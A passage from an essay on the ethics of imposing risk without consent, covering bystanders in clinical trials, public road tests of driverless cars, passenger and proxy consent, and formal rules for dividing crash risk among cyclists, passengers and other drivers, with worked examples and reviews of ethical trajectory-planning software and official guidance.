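The National Institutes of Health put the trial on hold. Members of the panel then argued more generally in *Science* that existing regulation and ethics oversight deal poorly with bystanders (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues 2018, *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*). Shah, who chaired the panel, said in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* that "no one is on the hook" and that *institutional review boards*, the committees that must approve human research in the United States, were responsible only for research subjects. The paper proposes that funding agencies watch for studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect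 themselves, where the risk is contentious and the social value uncertain. Outside reviewers would assess those studies and publish their opinion.

A Zika trial did eventually go ahead. *Peculiarities of Zika Immunity and Vaccine Development* describes a study that houses its volunteers, women who are neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, in an inpatient unit while they have the virus in their blood. Isolation is a considerable burden on the volunteers, but they can refuse it, and it protects outsiders who have no chance to refuse an infection. A driverless car can apply the same idea by going slower to protect cyclists, since the delay falls on passengers who chose the trip.

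Some writers would go further and seek the outsiders' consent too. The debate is especially sharp over *xenotransplantation*, the transplanting of animal organs into people, since the organs might carry a new animal virus. Barker and Polcrack (2001) want consent from each person whom such a transplant puts at risk. A surgeon could ask the patient's wife, but not everyone the patient might sit next to on a bus. The field's own *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (2026) keeps a less demanding framework, in which patients consent and their close contacts receive education about the risks.

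Steel explains that if bystanders had the same protection as subjects, every outsider burdened by a trial would have to agree to it and could withdraw at any time, even if that ended the trial. Almost every trial burdens outsiders, if only by making it harder to park near the hospital, so one neighbour could stop a cancer study over a minor inconvenience.

Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, gives a principled reason for treating research subjects and bystanders differently. Researchers use subjects as a means of doing the research but endanger bystanders only as a side effect, so bystanders' consent is less often required, even when the risks to both groups are similar and substantial. Everyday morality has a similar distinction. A man has to ask before using his neighbour's ladder, but if he uses his own and it might fall on the neighbour's fence, he mainly has to be careful.

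The obvious objection is that the virus makes a bystander just as ill as a volunteer. Steel cites the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds it hard to reconcile their different protections with their apparent moral equality. Walen can accept that their suffering matters equally and still hold that using someone requires a further permission. But he concludes only that bystanders' consent is needed less often. If a trial is likely to infect a volunteer's husband, the researchers know who he is and can easily telephone him, so not needing him for their data is a poor excuse for not asking his consent.

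SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research ethics, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that review boards identify and reduce risks to people outside a study, but it does not recommend a general requirement to get their consent. Boards should review only risks above the minimal level, so they would not routinely consider dangers no greater than those of daily life. They may arrange to inform the people exposed, or decide that telling them is unnecessary, impracticable or itself harmful. SACHRP is particularly concerned about people who are exposed unknowingly and cannot protect themselves.

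Sometimes it is enough to tell people about a risk without asking for their consent. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), a workshop report from OHRP, the US office that oversees the protection of research subjects, gives an example. A university fits some student rooms with showers and toilets that run on recycled water. The residents consent, receive free room and board, and know not to drink the water or brush their teeth with it. Their visitors don't know about the recycled water. Getting a signature from every visitor would be absurd, but a sign above the tap would prevent most of the danger.

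### Is a road test an experiment on passers-by?

Uber tested self-driving cars in Arizona with little regulatory oversight and without informing the public. In 2018, one of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and Uber suspended its tests there. In *Prototype Ethics*, a doctoral thesis on testing technology in everyday surroundings, Mollen (2025) treats such tests as research on the people who happen to be nearby. If so, Walen's distinction may count against the companies that run them.

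A road test arguably uses passers-by, because the company chooses a public street over an empty track for the sake of the people there. They behave in ways that engineers cannot fully predict or simulate, and without them the test would fail. The company also records them and can use the recordings to improve its product. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that companies should share the data that their autonomous vehicles collect about the public. Sharing it would be a reasonable return if the public is, in effect, helping with the research.

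The argument that a test only endangers the people nearby, rather than using them as research subjects, can start with a learner driver. She also needs other traffic, because she can't learn to merge in an empty car park. Yet nobody thinks she must get permission from each driver she meets. She learns from having other drivers around, not from putting them in danger, and her lesson goes best if there is no accident. In a drug trial, by contrast, the drug's effect on the subject's body is the result.

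The comparison with a learner seems right for a car that drives as safely as it can and records the trip. It fails when the engineers change the car's behaviour to see how people react. Suppose half the fleet passes cyclists at 1.5 metres and the other half at 1 metre, and the engineers count how many cyclists wobble. The cyclists passed at 1 metre run an extra risk to produce that data. The US definition of a human subject, as quoted by OHRP, includes a living person if a researcher obtains information about them through intervention or interaction and then uses it. The cyclists seem to fit this definition.

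In a cluster randomized trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as villages or hospital wards, to different treatments. In 2016 SACHRP, a US advisory committee, recommended that people exposed to the treatment in such trials should count as subjects even if nobody collects data about them. A company that gave different software to different districts and compared their accident figures would be doing something similar. But US research ethics rules mostly cover studies that the government conducts or funds, or that involve medical products. Mollen finds that tests of new technology outside the laboratory largely lack independent ethical oversight of this kind.

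Using people without asking first isn't always a serious wrong. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) reports an experiment in which hidden operators steered two robotic rubbish bins towards people at café tables in a New York plaza. The researchers wanted natural reactions, so they put up no notices and sought consent only after people had interacted with the robots. They used the people in the plaza, but the plaza's owner had agreed to the bins, and they had dropped an earlier plan for roaming chairs, which might have been a safety hazard. A woman who disliked the experiment lost a few moments of her lunch break, a far smaller harm than the death a test car can cause.

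(People in the plaza did want to know what the robots were for, and the researchers found that knowing would have changed how they behaved. The same fact gives researchers a motive to keep quiet and gives the public a reason to want to be told.)

Mollen uses the term *coupling* to explain why people who dislike road tests can't simply stay away. Before the test, a woman could walk down the street without being a research subject. Once it begins, she can refuse to take part only by staying off the street, so her walking there is poor evidence that she agrees. Mollen thinks that informed consent and a right to withdraw cannot be upheld in such research without severely altering it. A company can make refusal easier by testing on a few streets at published hours and leaving another route to the school, but it still can't assume that everyone who walks past the notice has consented.

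Steel argues that permission can also come through the law. In his view, researchers who obey the law of a legitimate democratic state already have the community's permission, because the community makes its rules through that state. This explains why a licensed driver does not need to ask each pedestrian for permission. It also gives some support to a licensed road test, apart from any support that city politics may add. But how much support it gives depends on the rules. A law that sets conditions for testing and requires public notice reflects a decision about the danger. Such a decision is harder to find in a case like Arizona's, where there was little oversight and the public did not know about the testing.

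The most defensible position is that an ordinary road test needs a good reason and public notice, and must pose no more risk to outsiders than competent human drivers do on the same streets. A test that deliberately makes passers-by less safe to learn from them needs their individual consent. Testers can't get that consent on a public street, so such a test belongs on a closed track with paid volunteers.

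### What a passenger agrees to

A woman who books a driverless taxi agrees to the ordinary danger of the trip as she could reasonably understand it. Her consent covers only the risk that remains after the company has taken proper care, so it does not excuse the company for using a sensor it knew was faulty.

A passenger's consent also doesn't cover driving that she has no reason to expect. She might be glad to ride in a car with the "altruistic" setting that Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated, which accepts more risk to protect others, but the company should tell her about it before she gets in. It should also tell her about a setting that speeds up the journey, such as "Mad Max".

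The company should ask passengers for separate consent to software it has not yet approved for general use. The experts on xenotransplantation see potential value in tiered consent, where a patient agrees separately to be approached, to be evaluated and to have the operation. A taxi app could similarly request separate consent for the ride, for experimental software and for the use of recordings from inside the car. A passenger who refuses the experimental software should still get an ordinary taxi at a similar price. If refusing means waiting 40 minutes in the rain, many people will agree even though they don't want to.

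How much she understands also matters. UW Medicine notes that, in multiple surveys, many research subjects did not fully understand the risks they had agreed to, even though they had usually been given more explanation than a taxi app provides. Two sentences on what is unusual about this car would be more useful than 30 pages of terms.

Consent to a journey is also harder to withdraw than consent to most things. The car can pull over on a city street when the passenger asks, but stopping at once on a motorway may be more dangerous than carrying on, so she needs to know before boarding how soon she will be able to get out.

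A passenger can accept a higher risk to herself, but she cannot accept one on behalf of a cyclist outside the car, and neither can a hundred consenting passengers. If a company says its customers knowingly chose a faster taxi, it has answered a complaint from those customers but still has to answer one from the cyclist.

### People who cannot consent

Parents' authority to consent for a child must have some limit. *Does benefit justify research with children?* treats the same question in medicine as part of the wider problem of imposing risk without consent. In *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, Binik (2017) compares four proposed limits for research that offers a child no direct medical benefit: the risks of routine medical examinations, of charitable activities, of family life and of daily life. She defends only the last, arguing that the risks of daily life are acceptable because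 they are part of a reasonable trade-off between personal safety and being able to pursue a meaningful life. For example, a child who never left the house would avoid the dangers of traffic but miss school and her friends.

The limit is better based on the risks a child faces in daily life in a reasonably safe place than on the risks a particular child normally faces. Some children's daily lives are already dangerous, so under the second measure a company could justify a riskier test next to a busy road than in a quiet suburb. Children who already live with the most dangerous traffic would then be exposed to the most dangerous software too.

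It also matters who gives permission. The small child on the way to the station is in the car with her mother and her aunt, who is driving. The mother can agree to the trip for her, but the aunt cannot agree to extra danger for someone else's child. If the aunt selects "Mad Max" without saying so, nobody entitled to accept that danger for the child has done so.

Adults who lack capacity raise a different worry. Research ethics often applies a *last resort rule*, under which researchers may enrol such people only if they could not do equally good research with people able to consent. For home robots, that suggests trying them with healthy adults before putting them in the home of a man with dementia. But *Including Research Subjects without Decision‐Making Capacity Only as Last Resort* (2026) takes seriously the charge that the rule can be patronizing, and considers limiting it to research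 whose risks are more than minor or moderate. The man may enjoy having the robot, and keeping him away from every slight danger also takes something from him. If he pushes it away whenever it approaches, that should normally stop it, whatever his daughter has signed. (Emergencies that leave no time to find a representative need separate rules.)

Even competent adults cannot make every risk acceptable by consenting to it. Research guidelines sometimes set limits by comparing a study's risks with others that adults take to help people, such as donating a kidney or fighting fires. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (2024) points out that such comparisons don't explain why those other risks are permissible. One plausible explanation is that consent lets a person take a risk for a reason of her own, but cannot create a reason where there isn't one. A buyer might sign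 a form accepting a car without a backup braking system because it is £200 cheaper. The company would still be wrong to sell it, and the car would also endanger people in its path who had not consented.

### A procedure for deciding

These arguments suggest an order in which to decide what each person on the list is owed.

1. Remove any danger that costs little to remove, and drop any plan whose remaining danger is out of proportion to its purpose. No signature changes this.
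2. Ask every competent adult who will use or ride in the system, whom the system uses to produce its results, or whom it exposes to more than everyday risk and its operators can identify beforehand. Anyone who refuses must be left out of the extra risk.
3. For someone who cannot consent, ask a person with the standing to decide for her, and keep her risk within that of a reasonably safe daily life unless she stands to gain from it herself. Treat her resistance as a reason to stop.
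4. Give people who meet the system regularly, but whom nobody can practically ask one by one, a way to object. Somebody with the power to change the system must answer the objection, though one objection need not stop it.
5. Inform people whose exposure is brief and no more than everyday, if knowing would help them protect themselves. Where it wouldn't help, they are owed care and, if something goes wrong, compensation.

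If a serious risk falls on people whom nobody can identify or ask, the operators should reduce it to an everyday level before they start, as the later Zika trial did by housing its volunteers. If every option exposes someone who has refused it, consent cannot settle the choice, which then depends on the risk rule.

Suppose a taxi company wants to try new lane-positioning software for three months on the street with the bicycle lane. It expects the software to make vehicle occupants safer and leave cyclists about as safe as before, but it isn't sure about the cyclists. Under step 1, it limits the test cars to 30 km/h until it knows more, which makes trips a minute or two longer. It asks for consent from the passengers and from the safety drivers behind the wheel, and the drivers must be able to refuse without losing their jobs. A road crew will be working at one end of the street for three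 weeks. The company asks them too, because it can find out who they are and they will be within reach of its cars all day. If any of them refuses, the cars use the next street until the crew has finished.

The company can't ask every cyclist and resident for consent, so it puts notices at both ends of the street and a telephone number on the cars, and gives the person who answers the phone the power to change the route. For a van driver who passes through once, the markings on the car are enough. Children walking to school cannot consent, and their parents aren't there to consent for them, so the company keeps the test cars off the street at those times. If the engineers later want to vary the passing distance to see how cyclists react, they have to do it somewhere else.

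In the household with the tea-carrying robot, the grandmother decides for herself whether she would rather use the robot or walk to the kitchen. She must be able to refuse the robot without losing her home. Mollen describes experimental houses on a Delft campus where the residents are also the research subjects, so leaving the experiment can mean moving out. The son is both a co-user who shares the hall and the toddler's father.

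As a father, he should not accept the plan as it stands. In the earlier figures, the robot raises the toddler's expected scalds from one per 10,000 cups to three. That increase is hard to defend when a cup with a lid costs a few pounds, even though the child gains something if his grandmother doesn't break her hip, and parents reasonably take small risks with one member of a family for the sake of another. If the lid, and a rule that the robot waits while the child is in the hall, bring the figure down to one scald per 20,000 cups, the toddler will be safer than he was before the robot came, and his father can agree.

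The cleaner comes every week, so the family can ask for her consent, and she should be able to switch the robot off while she works without losing the job. A courier at the door only needs to see that the robot is there and that it keeps its distance. The neighbour downstairs might suffer if the robot leaves a tap running, but a warning would hardly help her. A leak sensor under the sink and insurance that covers her ceiling would help her more.

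## Choosing a rule for dividing the risk

Suppose a driverless taxi with two adult passengers passes a cyclist while a van comes the other way. The taxi can take any of three positions in its lane. The table uses invented numbers to show each person's share of the risk, measured in serious injuries per million passes.

| | Cyclist | Each passenger | Van driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, near the cyclist | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
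| Position 2, in the middle | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Position 3, near the van | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

From position 1 to position 3, the cyclist's risk falls by three quarters and everyone else's rises fivefold. No position is best for all four people, so the designers need a *risk rule*, a principle for comparing ways of dividing risk.

### The main rules

One rule is to choose the lowest total. If R(i) is the risk share of person *i*, the taxi minimizes

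Σ R(i)

This favours position 2, with 8.5 injuries. The argument is that an injury is equally bad whoever suffers it, so the taxi should drive where it causes the fewest. But the cyclist's safety then depends on how many people are in the vehicle beside her. If the taxi were a bus with 30 passengers, each facing the same risks as a taxi passenger, the totals would be 23.5, 50.5 and 79.5. Under this rule, the bus should take position 1, which is twice as dangerous for the cyclist as position 2.

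A rule of equal shares minimizes the average gap between people:

Σ |R(i) − R(j)| ÷ number of pairs

The average gaps across the six pairs of people are 3.75, 1.25 and 0.25 for positions 1, 2 and 3, so position 3 is best under this rule. Used alone, the rule can lead to choices that make everyone worse off, which philosophers call *levelling down*. For example, a fourth position that gave each person a share of 3 would have no gaps, so it would rank above position 3 even though all four people would be in more danger.

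Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, treats equal shares of risk as the default but lets the aim of reducing total harm override it. He expects the two aims to conflict only rarely. Before a journey, motorists don't know which side of a dangerous encounter they will be on, so a policy that minimizes total harm gives most of them roughly equal prospects. This argument is less persuasive for someone who only cycles, because she always bears the cyclist's share of the risk.

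The worst-off rule looks only at the person in most danger and minimizes

max R(i)

The largest shares are 8, 4 and 2.5, so this rule also favours position 3. It never levels down, but it does not account for how many people are at risk. For the bus with 30 passengers, it would still favour position 3. Compared with position 2, that spares two cyclists and injures 31 other people.

A responsibility rule gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger. Each person gets a discount r(i), from 0 up to but not including 1, and the taxi minimizes

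Σ (1 − r(i)) × R(i)

Suppose the cyclist has just ridden through a red light and the designers set her discount at 0.5. The totals become 5.5, 6.5 and 8.5, so position 1 is now best, as it would be with any discount above 0.25. The taxi would double her risk of serious injury, compared with position 2, for an offence that normally carries a small fine.

The same formula can also protect her. Berkey argues that motorists should bear a greater share of the risk because they choose to travel in a way that seriously endangers others, while cyclists pose little danger and pedestrians none. A discount of 0.5 for the passengers and the van driver makes position 3 best. This use of the rule is easier to defend because it depends on the kind of vehicle someone is in and doesn't punish anyone for a mistake.

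A cap allows only options in which

R(i) ≤ R_max for every person

A cap of 5 excludes position 1, and a cap of 3 leaves only position 3. A cap of 2 excludes all three, so the taxi would have to do something else. If several options meet the cap, choosing between them requires another rule. Like any threshold for a single pass, a cap also lets small risks add up over many passes.

Commercial pressure favours a different rule: protect the occupants. Their combined shares of the risk are 1, 3 and 5, so position 1 is best for them. There is some reason to favour them a little. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a passenger may see the car as acting on her behalf and expect it to be partial to her and her family. The paper would count this as one factor among several.

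Berkey rejects giving occupants systematic priority. He expects wealthier people to get driverless cars first, so this would shift risk onto people who can't afford one. He concedes that if everyone could afford one, people who chose the safer car would have some claim to priority over people who still preferred to drive themselves. But this argument doesn't support giving them priority over cyclists, because bicycles are less dangerous to others than driverless cars are.

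### Extra weight for people who have not agreed

Goodall proposes that decisions about a road user's exposure to risk should consider "his vulnerability, voluntariness, and consent." He doesn't provide a formula, but an obvious one multiplies each person's share by a weight w(i) and minimizes the weighted total:

Σ w(i) × R(i)

The cyclist's share of the risk is so high partly because she has no metal shell around her, so an extra weight for vulnerability would count that fact twice. Voluntariness is a matter of degree. The passengers chose the taxi, while the van driver may be on the road because his employer sent him. Consent is easier to apply, because the passengers agreed to the ride and the two people outside did not. The table shows the weighted totals when the risk to people who haven't consented counts double.

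| Whose risk counts double | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 9.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| The cyclist's | 17.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| The cyclist's and the van driver's | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Theirs and one passenger's, if she is a child | 18.5 | 15.5 | 16.5 |

Doubling only the cyclist's weight makes position 3 best. The van driver has not agreed to anything either, and doubling his weight too makes positions 2 and 3 tie. If one of the passengers is a child, she cannot consent, and doubling her weight as well makes position 2 best again. As more people get the extra weight, the ranking tends to move back towards that of the simple total, since doubling everyone's weight leaves the ranking unchanged.

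So a designer who prefers position 3 needs a reason that applies to the cyclist but not to the van driver. Berkey's point about who brings danger to the road is such a reason, but lack of consent isn't.

Nobody has good grounds for choosing a weight of 2 over 1.3, so it is more useful to find the weights at which the best position changes. If only the cyclist's weight varies, position 1 is best below 0.75, position 2 between 0.75 and 1.5, and position 3 above 1.5. Moving from position 2 to position 3 spares two cyclists and injures three other people. The designers therefore only have to decide whether that exchange is acceptable, and people can discuss that without knowing any mathematics.

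A strict order of priority would avoid weights. Goodall discusses a design in which the car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might speed up for a 1 percent chance of avoiding another vehicle, even if braking would lead to a much milder collision. Weights avoid this mistake because they apply to shares of risk, which already include each collision's likelihood and severity.

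A more serious objection is that willing users could end up carrying everyone's risk. Suppose people outside the taxi have a weight of 10, and a new manoeuvre reduces the cyclist's and the van driver's shares to 1 each but raises each passenger's to 12. Its weighted total is 44, compared with 50 for position 3, so under this rule the taxi should choose it, even though it would injure 19 more passengers to spare 2.5 people outside. Passengers who learned of this might go back to driving themselves, and cyclists could then lose the benefit too.

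A passenger's consent limits what she can complain about, but her broken leg still matters as much as anyone else's. Designers could prevent most of the problems that come from treating her injury as less bad by capping her risk at what she would face with a careful human driver and by keeping the weights small. If an injury to someone outside counts twice as much as an injury to a passenger, the taxi never accepts more than two extra injuries among passengers to spare one person outside.

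### An ethical trajectory planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, implemented several of these rules in working software. Their planner generates many paths for the next few moments and estimates the risk each path creates for every road user. It groups the paths by whether they meet requirements that include a cap on risk, follows the best-scoring path in the best available group, and then repeats the process.

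The planner scores harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate, which the researchers fitted to US crash records, depends on the speed, angle and area of impact and on how heavy the two parties are. It includes the change in speed that each party undergoes:

Δv(A) = m(B) ÷ (m(A) + m(B)) × relative speed

Here m is mass. If a 2,000 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with her bicycle, she undergoes about 95 percent of the change in speed and the car about 5 percent. The estimate leaves out age and gender.

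The planner then combines four rules into a single cost:

J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

J_B is the average risk, which ranks the options the same way as total risk when the number of people is fixed. J_E is the average gap in risk between road users. J_M is the greatest harm that could happen to anyone, raised to a power of at least 1, and J_R is the discount for responsibility. The planner also adds terms for comfort and lost time when it has a path that meets all its requirements. Otherwise, it compares paths by risk alone.

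Unlike the worst-off rule above, the worst-off term, J_M, ignores probability. In the passing example, the worst possible outcome in every position is a fatal collision with the cyclist, so the term is about the same for all three positions and hardly affects the choice. Slowing down would reduce the term because a slower collision does less harm.

Responsibility comes from three sources: breaking traffic rules, driving a heavy vehicle, and having had room to avoid the collision, as when one car runs into the back of another. The discount on a responsible person's risk is always less than 1, because at 1 the planner would ignore that risk completely. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs from one who is running for her life, and that software may not be able to tell them apart.

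(The formula for J_R needs care. As printed, it adds up the discounted risks without dividing by the number of road users, while J_B does divide. With four road users, any discount above a quarter would then make the cost fall as that person's danger rose, so the car would gain by endangering her. The researchers say they want to prevent exactly this, so they presumably intended both terms to be averages.)

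The ethical planner was tested in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" planner that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, those to people outside the car were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk was similar. The results for simulated accidents were less clear. Harm to other road users as a whole was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few accidents to compare.

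The simulation left out responsibility because the other road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car. It also tested the remaining rules together with equal weights. It is therefore good evidence that a planner should take other people's risk into account, but it doesn't show whether this combination works better than minimizing total risk.

Equal weights are not neutral, either. In the passing example, the average risk hardly varies between positions (2.375, 2.125 and 2.375), while the average gap varies a lot. With equal weights, position 3 is best because its gap is the smallest. Position 2 is best only if the gap has less than a quarter of the weight. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, critics of the planner have objected that some of its principles can directly oppose each other. They do in this example, but the formula has weights to settle such conflicts. Setting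 those weights is the ethical decision, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave it to a future social consensus.

### Its successors

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the same cost terms, except responsibility, to train a driving program by trial and error. The program earns rewards for making progress and must keep its expected ethical cost below a limit. The limit applies to the combined cost, so one person's risk can still be high if other people's is low.

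They trained it on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios and tested it on 75 new ones. At the strictest limit, the average risk to others was 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version that counted only its own risk and 0.398 for a more basic program with no ethical cost. The ethical version also faced less risk itself than the selfish one, 0.029 against 0.041. But at the loosest limit the selfish version faced slightly less risk, so protecting others doesn't always protect the car. The results also varied a lot between scenarios.

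The planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues published in 2026 goes back to a simpler rule. Its "collective" setting has no term for equality or for the worst-off. The planner also estimates risk as other drivers face it, so in one merging scenario the car took a narrow gap when those drivers could predict its movements well. When they could not, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back.

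Like the other two planners, it calculates one risk value per vehicle, no matter how many people are inside. If the taxi with two passengers counts once, positions 2 and 3 tie at 7. A bus with 30 passengers would also count once, which protects the cyclist from being outnumbered but seems unfair to the passengers.

The planners also differ in whether they give cyclists priority. Li and Okhrin treat all road users equally, though they note that extra weights would be easy to add. *BAP-SRL* (2026), a planner for junctions with mixed traffic, starts with a fixed priority for each type of road user and adjusts it as the danger changes. Its designers justify giving vulnerable road users higher priority on the grounds that hitting them is physically and ethically more serious.

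### Waiting behind the cyclist

In one of Li and Okhrin's test scenarios, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The program without ethical costs tries to overtake, leaving an uncomfortably small gap. The ethical program stays behind her. A taxi in the passing example could do the same:

| | Cyclist | Each passenger | Van driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

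The van driver's share is 0 because the taxi stays well clear of him. Waiting is better than every position in the first table under every rule, so if injury were the only thing at stake, the taxi should never pass. Waiting has the lowest total, the smallest average gap (0.15) and the lowest maximum, and it is safest for the occupants.

Waiting also takes up the passengers' time. If it delays each of them by 30 seconds, the total over a million passes is about 16,700 hours. Passing in position 2 saves those hours but causes 7.8 more serious injuries than waiting. Goodall quotes two values that the US transport department used in 2015: $13.30 for an hour of a traveller's time and $9.4 million for preventing a death. At those values, the time saved is worth about $28,000 per additional serious injury. Passing would be worthwhile only if a serious injury were at most about 0.3 percent as bad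 as a death.

The answer is less clear on a long, narrow road. If waiting takes ten minutes, the time saved is worth about $570,000 per injury, or 6 percent of the value of preventing a death. The risk of waiting also grows with the distance, and a driver stuck behind the taxi may lose patience and overtake them both.

The weight a planner gives to time can therefore matter more than its rule for dividing risk. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues adds lost time and risk together for any path that meets the requirements. If the designers set the weight on time too high, the car will overtake when it should wait, however fairly it divides the risk. The cap provides some protection. In one of their illustrations, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the cap, so the car has to stay behind them.

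In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put a similar case to 18 experts on automated vehicles. A car whose passenger has an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. The opposite lane is empty, but double yellow lines forbid crossing into it. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the law. The researchers conclude that a car should be able to make limited, justified departures from the rules when strict obedience would undermine important values.

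That seems sensible when a car crosses the line to give a cyclist more room. It is a weaker excuse when the car crosses to save time for a passenger who got up late, since the passenger, unlike the cyclist, chose to use the car.

### Where people put the car

Participants in Krügel and Uhl's German survey could move a car sideways but could not make it wait. Each saw one of 29 traffic situations and chose from 99 positions between two other road users. The researchers told them that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, that the car could not hit both road users, and that moving closer to either one made hitting it more likely. Red bars showed the likelihood of each collision. Of the 4,104 participants, only the 1,807 who answered two comprehension questions correctly could finish the survey.

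When each of the other cars had one person in it, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. They moved it away from a fuller car by roughly two of the 99 positions for each extra person. Misunderstanding where a collision was least likely does not explain this shift. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 51 participants to find the safest position for themselves as passengers, and on average they chose the middle.

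These choices fit the lowest-total rule better than the worst-off rule. The middle position minimizes the risk to whoever is in most danger, no matter how many people are in each car, so moving away from the fuller car makes sense only if the number of people matters. But participants saw bars rather than exact probabilities, so the survey can't show whether they moved as far as the lowest-total rule would require.

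Cyclists received slightly more room than motorists travelling alone. This difference could be chance when the car on the other side held one person, but it was clearer when that car held four or five. Since every collision was fatal, the extra room can't easily reflect the cyclist's vulnerability. Krügel and Uhl suggest that one could justify it by the lower risk that cyclists impose on others, which is close to Berkey's argument.

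Imagining themselves inside the car made surprisingly little difference to participants' choices. In earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but didn't want to buy one. People may be more generous when the danger to themselves is small. Participants may also have been more generous because they only had to move a slider, and the survey didn't ask them to pay for such a car or ride in it.

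In his dissertation, Krügel reviews broader objections to basing the ethics of driverless cars on surveys. Preferences can be prejudiced, most participants have little experience of the technology, and a survey collects choices without testing the reasons for them. These are good objections to programming the average answer into a car, but weaker ones to using surveys to find out which rules the public would find hard to accept. The main limitation of the weights discussed above is that the researchers never varied who had consented, so we can't infer from their results how much extra weight the public would give to someone who had not consented.

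### Official guidance

The German ethics commission of 2017 came closest to a rule about consent. It held that parties involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice parties who are not involved. A pedestrian on the pavement is plainly uninvolved and the van driver is plainly involved. The cyclist is harder to place because she takes part in traffic but creates little of its danger. If she counts as uninvolved, the rule counts against position 1, where the taxi protects its passengers at her expense.

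However, the commission wrote this rule for accidents that the car can no longer avoid, and a few injuries per million passes can only loosely be called a sacrifice. The commission also accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, which suggests position 2. Evans and colleagues note that it forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age or gender. The extra weight for a child passenger would therefore have to be based on her inability to consent, and even then it might be too close to a distinction by age.

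The European Commission's expert group treats crash dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk and recommends shared ethical principles for doing so. Geisslinger and colleagues report that it also wants vulnerable road users to be protected about as well as everyone else. Only position 3 comes close to that, but it may break the group's condition that road users' risk should not rise compared with manual driving. If human drivers usually pass in position 2, position 3 increases the van driver's risk from 1.5 to 2.5. Waiting behind the cyclist meets both conditions, unlike any of the three positions.

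Suryana and colleagues find the group's advice valuable for crashes but think it doesn't fully address everyday conflicts, such as those between a passenger's hurry and a cyclist's comfort.

Britain is taking a different approach, based on how a good driver behaves. The law requires the government to frame its safety principles so that automated vehicles match careful and competent human drivers and make the roads safer overall. The consultation document, *Automated vehicles*, proposes judging the cars by their behaviour, including how they anticipate hazards and interact with other road users. People in public workshops also tended to describe careful driving as a set of behaviours rather than as a statistic. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had suggested also requiring transparent, risk-based decisions. The government instead wrote principles specific to automated vehicles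 on keeping within the limits of their authorization and suiting the territory where they drive.

The draft has ten principles, and the full system should be in force in the second half of 2027, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The principles cover protecting vulnerable road users, among other areas, according to *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) by ITS UK, a transport technology association that supports the draft.

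A standard of good behaviour can settle many cases without anyone having to calculate each person's share of the risk. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, tells drivers to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 mph, and to wait if they can't. An inspector can check that with a camera, and a cyclist can know what to expect. But on a wider street the taxi may have another half metre to spare, and careful, competent drivers could reasonably give it either to the cyclist or to the van.

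## How expeditions decide when everyone shares the danger

A risk rule that sets a taxi's route can't settle whether a group of people should accept a danger they will all face together. Mountaineers and backcountry skiers, who ski on natural slopes away from resorts, face that question on most trips. Consent ought to be easier for them than for the people around a driverless car, because there are only a few of them and each one chose to come, but they still get the decision wrong. *A scoping review of human factors in avalanche decision-making* (Hetland, Hetland and colleagues, 2025) reports that in about 90 percent of fatal avalanche accidents, the victim or someone in the same group set off the avalanche.

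### What members agree to before they leave

The outdoor educator Hunt (2000) argues in *Ethical Foundations of Wilderness Risk Management* that how much danger is acceptable on a trip depends on its purpose and on what the participants have agreed to. He compares the catalogues of two outdoor schools under invented names. "Oak Creek" teaches courage and compassion, and assures students that the risks they meet will be more apparent than real. "Cedar Creek" trains leaders for extreme terrain and warns that the risk of serious injury or death is unavoidable. An Oak Creek student who ends up on a dangerous ridge has not agreed to be there, even if she signed a form.

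The Cedar Creek warning doesn't cover every danger either. Hunt has often seen instructors who were bored with the usual route take students up a riskier one. He compares them to an airline pilot who shuts down one of four engines before landing just for novelty, which puts the passengers at more risk without benefiting them.

Beginners are hard to inform properly because they can't fully understand a danger they have never faced. Hunt answers that understanding comes gradually, so instructors should keep discussing the risks during the trip and ask for consent again. Instructors also need to know what the students have already heard. At one well-known school, Hunt asked some 95 field instructors whether they had read the latest material sent to their students, and none had. Catalogue photographs of smiling people in safe places can mislead students. Hunt would rather a school overstated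 the risks than understated them to fill its courses. Overstating is probably the better mistake, although exaggerating every risk makes it hard to tell which dangers matter.

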